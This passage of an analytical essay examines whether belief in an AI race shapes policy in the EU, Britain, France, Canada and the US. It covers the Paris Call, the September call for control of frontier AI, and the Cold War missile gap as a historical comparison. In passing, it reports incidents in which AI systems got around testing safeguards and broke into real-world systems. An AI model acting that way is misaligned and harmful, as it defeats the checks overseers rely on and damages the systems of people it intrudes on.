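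Von der Leyen also said that Europe needed at least €500 billion. Xinhua describes this as the cost of technological sovereignty in general, while Trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) says it would pay for computing power and Europe's own leading models, among other things. She hopes to raise it from private investors and the next EU budget. The figure is an estimate of what Europe would need, although the headline of NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) makes it sound like an existing programme. The gigafactories would account for about 6% of the total.

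At the end of November, the European Commission received a blueprint for closing a "widening" AI gap with the United States and China, NewsIreland.EU reported. The EU's envoy for industrial AI, who produced the blueprint, warned that Europe would fall further behind without immediate action, according to EUbusiness. The envoy wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030 and to concentrate on areas such as health, manufacturing and robotics. The capacity target will be hard to hit because American and Chinese companies are also adding capacity. The choice of industries suits a long competition in using AI.

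One European project does aim at frontier AI. On 2 December seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, launched the European Future AI Initiative with the Commission (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). It will combine public computing power with private investment in a new research laboratory. The initial funding is more than €1 billion, and the laboratory is due to open in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). That sum is about 0.2% of what von der Leyen says Europe needs. A government that expected AGI to arrive within three years and decide the race could hardly think this was enough to win. The laboratory could still give Europe trained researchers and a fallback if foreign companies withdrew their models.

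Europe would still depend on the United States. The gigafactories will probably run on American chips, and the US government could restrict their supply. Europe has some leverage too, because chip-makers need machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the most advanced chips.

### Has fear of losing softened the EU's rules?

Belief in an AI race has probably weakened EU regulation, but mainly the rules for ordinary uses of AI. In February 2025, the week that Vice President Vance criticised European regulation in Paris, the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. Officials must have prepared that decision before he spoke, and they explained it by saying that EU governments and legislators were unlikely to agree on the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by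 up to 16 months. It said that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, but also that the delay would help European competitiveness.

The proposal left largely unchanged the Act's safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties fall mostly on American companies, so keeping them places little burden on European firms, with Mistral the main exception. Fear of falling behind gives the EU more reason to relax rules for European companies that use AI than for foreign companies that build it.

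### Britain from Bletchley to the Paris Call

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, warned that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he mentioned superintelligence. A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration recognising that AI might cause catastrophic harm. His government also founded the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

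The Labour government that followed talked more about growth. In January 2025 it published a plan to build data centres and spread AI through public services. The next month the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, partly because it thought the declaration contained too little on national security. The institute kept testing advanced models under its new name, and in the summer of 2026 it reported an AI incident of its own.

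Ministers could have made any of these decisions without changing their minds about superintelligence. A government with a weak economy has reason to talk about jobs whatever it expects from AI, and "security" covers hacking and terrorism as well as loss of control over AI.

In November 2026 Britain signed the Paris Call, a declaration that names loss of control as a risk. Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). These steps suggest renewed interest in the dangers Sunak described, but they are weak evidence of what ministers now think about AGI or superintelligence, because the Paris Call mentions neither.

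### France wants to win, Canada wants a say

President Emmanuel Macron of France speaks as though he believes both that AI is dangerous and that there is an AI race. On 9 November, when he hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call, he said that AI posed "real risks to our collective security". Three weeks later, at a conference of European technology companies, he said of Europe, "we can win this race and we want to win this race".

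The projects he was promoting show that by winning he meant industrial leadership. They include low-emission aircraft, AI models for designing and testing vehicles, and chips for cars, aerospace and robots, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The French presidency, which was promoting the projects, estimated that those of the eight main companies could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035. A country can compete for industrial leadership while asking for safety rules, as long as the rules don't mainly burden its own firms.

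Canada's government has moved towards caution. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, its first minister for AI, said he wanted to emphasise warnings and regulation less and economic benefits more. Canada had already promised up to C$2 billion for domestic computing power, so it shared Europe's worry about dependence. In autumn 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney signed two international statements on controlling AI. Since Solomon spoke, AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and the first statement, in September, cited these recent incidents as a reason.

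### Two calls for control

Norway and Finland led the September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries had signed it, as had von der Leyen. The signatories asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That last task is the closest they came to a plan for AGI, and it wouldn't require them to agree on what AGI is.

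The signatories, by then from 21 countries, called on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", but did not ask governments to require it by law. This is weaker than the account by Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, which reports that they wanted mandatory testing. The September text also does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "race", though Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute described leaders at the UN that week as calling to rein in a "superintelligence race" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). Some leaders may have done so in speeches.

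The Paris Call goes into more detail. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, which has three main parts:

- Governments, researchers and companies will develop a common framework for testing frontier models. They will publish any findings that aren't sensitive in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose their models' known risks and build in ways to shut the models down, including during training and internal use.
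- Governments and companies will share warnings about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

Several of these promises have large gaps. Developers agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They promised strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires little of a company whose government sets none. On incidents, the signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration was too weak.

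*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) gives the first list of signatories, with six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but does not include Sakana AI.

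The United States didn't sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. That fits Trump's rejection at the UN of global control of AI. China, Google and Meta didn't sign either. The companies' choices partly match their views on how fast AI should be developed. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), leading figures at OpenAI and Anthropic have urged a slowdown, while Meta's head wants to press ahead.

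The table compares support for the two calls and for the European laboratory. It uses the September list as of 21 September and the Dutch list for the Paris Call.

| | September call | Paris Call | European laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| Britain | No | Yes | No |
| United States, China | No | No | No |

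Finland and the Netherlands supported all three, so a government can fear both dependence and loss of control. Only five of the 20 countries on the September list are also on the Paris list, but this may reflect diplomacy more than belief. Both statements stayed open to new signatures, and Macron may have preferred to lead his own initiative. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned France's absence from the September call. The Paris text also suits French interests better in one respect, because it defends the benefits of open-weight models, which Mistral publishes.

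### Guterres's one-year deadline

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged UN members to develop a framework within a year for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that others could learn from them.

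The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him comparing AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments "acted to hold their makers to account". The comparison supports oversight, but governments would have a lot of work to do in a year. Aviation regulators can inspect an aircraft against detailed standards built up over decades, while governments don't yet agree on how to test AI systems for loss of control.

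For many countries at the Barbados summit, access to AI mattered as much as its dangers. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power. These countries share Europe's fear of dependence but can't afford gigafactories. Their desire for access may also help Guterres, because a framework that offers computing power and expertise gives them a reason to join that a list of restrictions wouldn't.

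China may find a UN framework easier to accept than the Paris Call, since official Chinese writers criticise small groups that make AI rules outside the UN. The United States is the larger obstacle, because Trump opposes global rules and most of the leading AI companies are American. A framework without the United States could still affect those companies if other countries wrote it into law, as the EU has done with its AI Act. The companies would then have to comply or give up customers in those countries. But a government that feared losing access to American models might hesitate to enforce such a law.

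## Do beliefs drive policy or justify it?

The European Commission may have proposed delaying its AI rules because it feared falling further behind the United States and China, or it may have wanted to please European companies and cited competitiveness as a respectable reason. Most policies that leaders defend by talking about an AI race raise the same doubt. A belief causes a policy only if the leader would have chosen differently without it, and nobody can observe what the leader would have done.

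People often become more convinced of the case for a decision after making it. A president may sincerely believe in an AI race that he first mentioned because it was useful, so his sincerity doesn't show whether the belief drove his policy.

### Five rival explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Business interests | Policy follows the wishes of well-connected companies | Trump refused when the heads of leading AI companies asked for a slowdown |
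| Party coalitions | Politicians treat AI as their party treats other industries | Republicans disagree about selling chips to China |
| Public opinion | Rules tighten when voters worry, especially before elections | Congress put off its main AI safety bills until after the 2026 election |
| Older rivalry with China | Washington restricts many technologies, and started before AGI seemed near | The rivalry could justify either selling China chips or withholding them |
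| Reaction to incidents | Policy changes soon after something goes wrong, and deals with that problem | Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 without any accident to prompt him |

Rivalry with China is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from belief in an AI race. The US government restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and would probably have limited some chip sales to China even if nobody had mentioned AGI. Party affiliation is a strong explanation for deregulation, because an administration that was cutting environmental rules would probably have cut AI rules too.

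Some of these explanations depend on leaders' beliefs. If a company persuades a minister that China is about to win the AI race, and the minister then drops a safety law, both the company's interests and the minister's belief helped cause the decision. Similarly, incidents change policy only through what leaders conclude from them.

### How political scientists look for causes

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), a standard book on how leaders misread one another, Robert Jervis argued that leaders fit new information into what they already believe. This is often sensible, just as a scientist is right not to abandon a good theory over one odd result. But a leader who expects hostility can find signs of it in almost anything a rival does. Leaders also tend to see a rival's actions as more planned and centralised than they are. An American official might therefore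 see unrelated decisions by DeepSeek, Alibaba and a provincial government as steps in one Chinese plan.

Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane asked when ideas matter to leaders who are also pursuing their interests. In *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993), they described three ways in which ideas can affect a choice:

- Leaders who don't know which policy would serve their interests can use an idea as a road map.
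- When several policies would serve a group about equally well, a shared idea can help its members agree on one.
- Once governments have built laws and agencies around an idea, it can affect policy long after people stop believing it.

Goldstein and Keohane began by assuming that interests alone explain a policy, and credited ideas only with what interests could not explain. By that standard, rivalry with China explains why the US government cares about chips, but a belief about AGI might explain why it withholds them from China instead of selling them.

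Researchers can use process tracing to check whether a belief drove a policy. They follow the decision step by step, using documents, interviews and dates, to see whether the belief came before the decision and whether the people deciding used it. They also ask whether a rival explanation would have left the same evidence. Timing can rule out a belief as the cause but can't prove it was, because many other things come before any decision.

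President Biden introduced his first big chip controls in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. According to Transformer, key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after that release. Fear of Chinese AGI is therefore unlikely to be why most of them supported the controls, although a few of the people who worked on them had been thinking about very powerful AI for years. The belief in a broader technological contest fits the dates better. In September 2022, three weeks before the controls, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

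### The missile gap

Historians know far more about the "missile gap" than about any decision on AI, because they can now read the secret estimates and many of the presidents' papers.

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Soviet long-range bombers, called Bisons. Air Force analysts assumed the Soviets had built about twice that number, and the official 1956 forecast was that they could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. Then CIA economists noticed that the bombers' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14 or 20 to 24, but never in 15 to 19. The factory was making planes in batches of five, not ten, so the forecast was about twice as high as it should have been.

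In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, soon after its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, American analysts then gave up their bomber forecast but kept the underlying assumption that Moscow wanted a force big enough to attack America's bases and cities. In November they predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan writes that the Air Force had essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the same number. Jervis's theory would predict this, since the analysts protected their main belief by changing a detail to fit the evidence.

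An official history in the same collection compares the forecast that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the true numbers, which analysts worked out later:

| Middle of | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force's forecast | Agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The United States had 42 ICBMs in mid-1961, so there was a gap, but in America's favour.

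The American armed services' forecasts of Soviet missile numbers matched their budget interests suspiciously well. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, predicted the most Soviet ones. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted the fewest. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Lanphier argued that the Soviets could hardly have the forecast 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960 if they had tested only six. He was right that the two numbers were inconsistent, but the CIA's count was correct and the forecast was wrong.

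Interests can't fully explain the mistake, though. The Army and Navy still expected about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, more than ten times the true number. The CIA didn't buy missiles, but its estimates were also much too high. Nearly everyone in American intelligence assumed the Soviets wanted to be able to strike first. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, contributed to the mistake by boasting in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs.

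President Eisenhower doubted there was a gap. He had asked an aide what became of the missing bombers, and learned that the forecast had depended on a second factory the Soviets never built. He also knew about spy flights over the Soviet Union that he couldn't mention in public. John F. Kennedy, as a senator and then as a presidential candidate, said America was falling behind. The two men had different beliefs and wanted different policies, but Kennedy also had less information and an election to win. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day suggests comparing what Kennedy said before and after he received an intelligence briefing during the 1960 campaign. If he toned down his claims afterward, that would suggest he had believed them.

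### When the error became known

Sources differ on when American leaders realised there was no missile gap. In JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kaplan said that the people in power understood this by about March 1961. But the official estimate that June still put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100, and according to the CIA collection, the true picture became clear only later in the summer. By then the agencies had better satellite photographs and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the West and called the missile gap a hoax.

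The US intelligence estimate of 21 September 1961 cut the estimated number of Soviet long-range missiles to 10–25 (State Department, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*, 1961). The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed and put it at about 50, partly because he thought Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a large missile force. But Khrushchev was being aggressive partly to hide how few missiles he had.

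### The missiles America built anyway

Within months of taking office, Kennedy had already begun a military build-up, obtaining two extra rounds of defence money that together raised the defence budget by more than 15%. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, argues that the administration kept the myth of a missile gap alive to justify the build-up. But the estimates of early 1961 were uncertain, so Kennedy may have been guarding against a danger he couldn't yet rule out.

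That excuse was much weaker by the autumn. Yet in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara proposed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, 900 of them in fixed silos. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos alone. McNamara calculated that the armed services' larger plans would cost about $10 billion more over five years and achieve very little. In his middle scenario for 1965, after a Soviet attack, either force would destroy 80% of the industrial floor space in large Soviet cities. He also warned that trying to build a force able to disarm the Soviets in a first strike might provoke an arms race.

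Many of Kennedy's advisers thought McNamara's plan was too big. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* records that most of those reviewing it believed the forces were larger than military reasons alone could justify, and that the new intelligence strengthened the case for fewer. It also raises the worry that the public would think even these forces too small, since many Americans believed security required ever more missiles. According to Kaplan, the White House wanted 600 Minutemen, but McNamara told Kennedy that 1,000 was the lowest number the military chiefs would accept.

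Correcting the mistake had some effect. McNamara asked for only 100 more silo-based Minutemen in the 1963 budget, when the Air Force wanted 600, and planned to cut yearly funding for strategic forces from $9.3 billion to $4.1 billion by 1967. But public opinion still seemed to be an obstacle two years later. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), Gordon, the budget director, advised that Congress and the public might now accept a slower build-up if the president strongly supported it. On his expected assumptions, going from 950 to 1,400 Minutemen would raise the destruction of Soviet industry only from 82% to 90%.

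The false belief therefore helps explain the urgency of early 1961, but it can't explain why the United States still planned for 1,000 Minutemen after the September estimate. Bargaining with the military, fear of looking weak and caution about future Soviet missiles explain that better. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, which includes a draft paper from 1968, similarly says that the official estimates contributed to the start of the crisis but didn't cause it.

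The best evidence of what Kennedy thought afterwards comes from his secret recordings. In one, McNamara blames the myth of the missile gap on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy jokes that he had helped to spread it, as a patriotic and misguided man. He had no reason to expect the public to hear this, so it is much better evidence than a speech. But he said it after the error was known, so it doesn't show what he believed during the campaign.

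### What carries over to AI

AI policies can outlast the beliefs behind them. If US leaders concluded that China wasn't trying to build AGI, companies would still own half-built data centres, officials would still have chip controls to enforce, and politicians would still fear looking weak on China. The arguments for these policies might change while the policies stayed much the same, as when McNamara began to describe missiles as insurance.

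Officials can also repeat the Air Force's reasoning by treating China's hostility as evidence that it has a secret AGI programme. Beijing's threats towards Taiwan are real, but they provide very little evidence about whether such a programme exists.

Correcting a mistaken belief about who is ahead can be dangerous too. In the autumn of 1961, the US deputy defence secretary announced that America was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons. The historian Tim Naftali argued at the Kennedy Library event that this made Khrushchev feel so insecure that he pressured the United States around the world in 1962, which led to the Cuban missile crisis. Other historians give Khrushchev additional motives, such as protecting Cuba. But if Naftali is right, an American president who boasts about a huge lead in AI could frighten Beijing as much as one who announces a race.

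The comparison fails in an important way, because satellites eventually made it possible to count Soviet launchers, but no one can photograph an intention to build AGI. At the same event, the historian John Prados explained the difference using Boston's trains. People can count the trains running today without knowing what officials will decide about replacing them in ten years.

Chinese AI is also easier for Americans to assess than Soviet forces were. Soviet leaders exaggerated their forces and kept foreigners away from them. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so Americans can test them and see that they are only months behind American models. American officials are therefore less likely to be wrong about how good Chinese AI is than about what China's government wants to do with it.

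### Three tests for AI

If beliefs drive AI policy, private records should match what leaders say in public. Policy should also change after beliefs change, and leaders with similar interests but different beliefs should make different choices. No one of these results would be decisive, but all three together would be hard to explain another way.

The Biden administration is the best available case for comparing private records with public words. Two days before Biden left office in January 2025, Axios reported on its conversations with his senior aides. Transformer quotes the report as saying that every conversation "came back to China". By this account, the only aim of every move was to stop China from beating America in AI.

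The aides spoke anonymously, so they had less reason to perform for voters, and what they said matched Sullivan's public 2022 speech. But they expected Axios to publish their views, and they may have wanted the administration to look tough on China as it left office. Rendall and colleagues cite the Axios report as evidence that a race narrative had taken hold. That is a safer use of the report than treating it as proof of why officials acted.

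The remarks are moderate evidence that the aides privately believed in an AI race with China, but weak evidence that this belief caused their policies, because an older fear of China could explain both the belief and the policies. The remarks also don't show that the aides expected AGI to settle the race. Better evidence may come from Biden's presidential records, which people can start requesting in January 2030, but the government will probably keep many national security papers secret for longer.

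Some policies changed after beliefs did, as would be expected if beliefs drive policy. In 2026, the Trump administration issued its order on hacking after the alarm about Mythos, and reached its accord with AI companies after break-ins by AI systems. Each measure addressed the danger that had just become obvious. Business interests alone don't easily explain why the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

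This is only moderate evidence that beliefs about specific dangers changed policy, because officials may also have been responding to voters or to pressure from Congress, and no internal papers show how they decided. It isn't evidence that a belief in AGI was responsible. Trump talked about the race in the same way throughout, so his belief in it was compatible with both light and heavier government control.

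The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted America to lead, but they had different policies on selling chips to China. Officials who feared Chinese AGI tried to withhold chips, while officials who thought AGI was far off were more willing to sell them, as we would expect if beliefs drive policy.

But the two administrations had different interests. Transformer describes the Biden administration's approach as close to Anthropic's, and several of Trump's advisers as having ties to technology investors who favoured looser rules. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Nvidia's donation was a tiny share of the $239 million the fund raised, so it is poor evidence that the company bought a policy. The donations do show that companies were trying to win favour.

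Trump's government stopped sales of one Nvidia chip in April 2025 and reversed that decision a few months later, without any known change in what it expected from AGI. This is another reason the comparison is weak evidence that beliefs about AGI determined chip policy.

A fairer comparison would be between politicians from the same party who face similar pressures. Ritchie Torres and Jill Tokuda, two of the House Democrats at the June 2025 hearing on AI and China, come close to meeting those conditions. Torres stressed the power that winning the AI race would bring and asked about a Manhattan Project. Tokuda stressed loss of control and asked about containing a rogue AI. Their beliefs probably explain the difference in their questions better than party or business interests do, but asking a question at a hearing commits a politician to very little.
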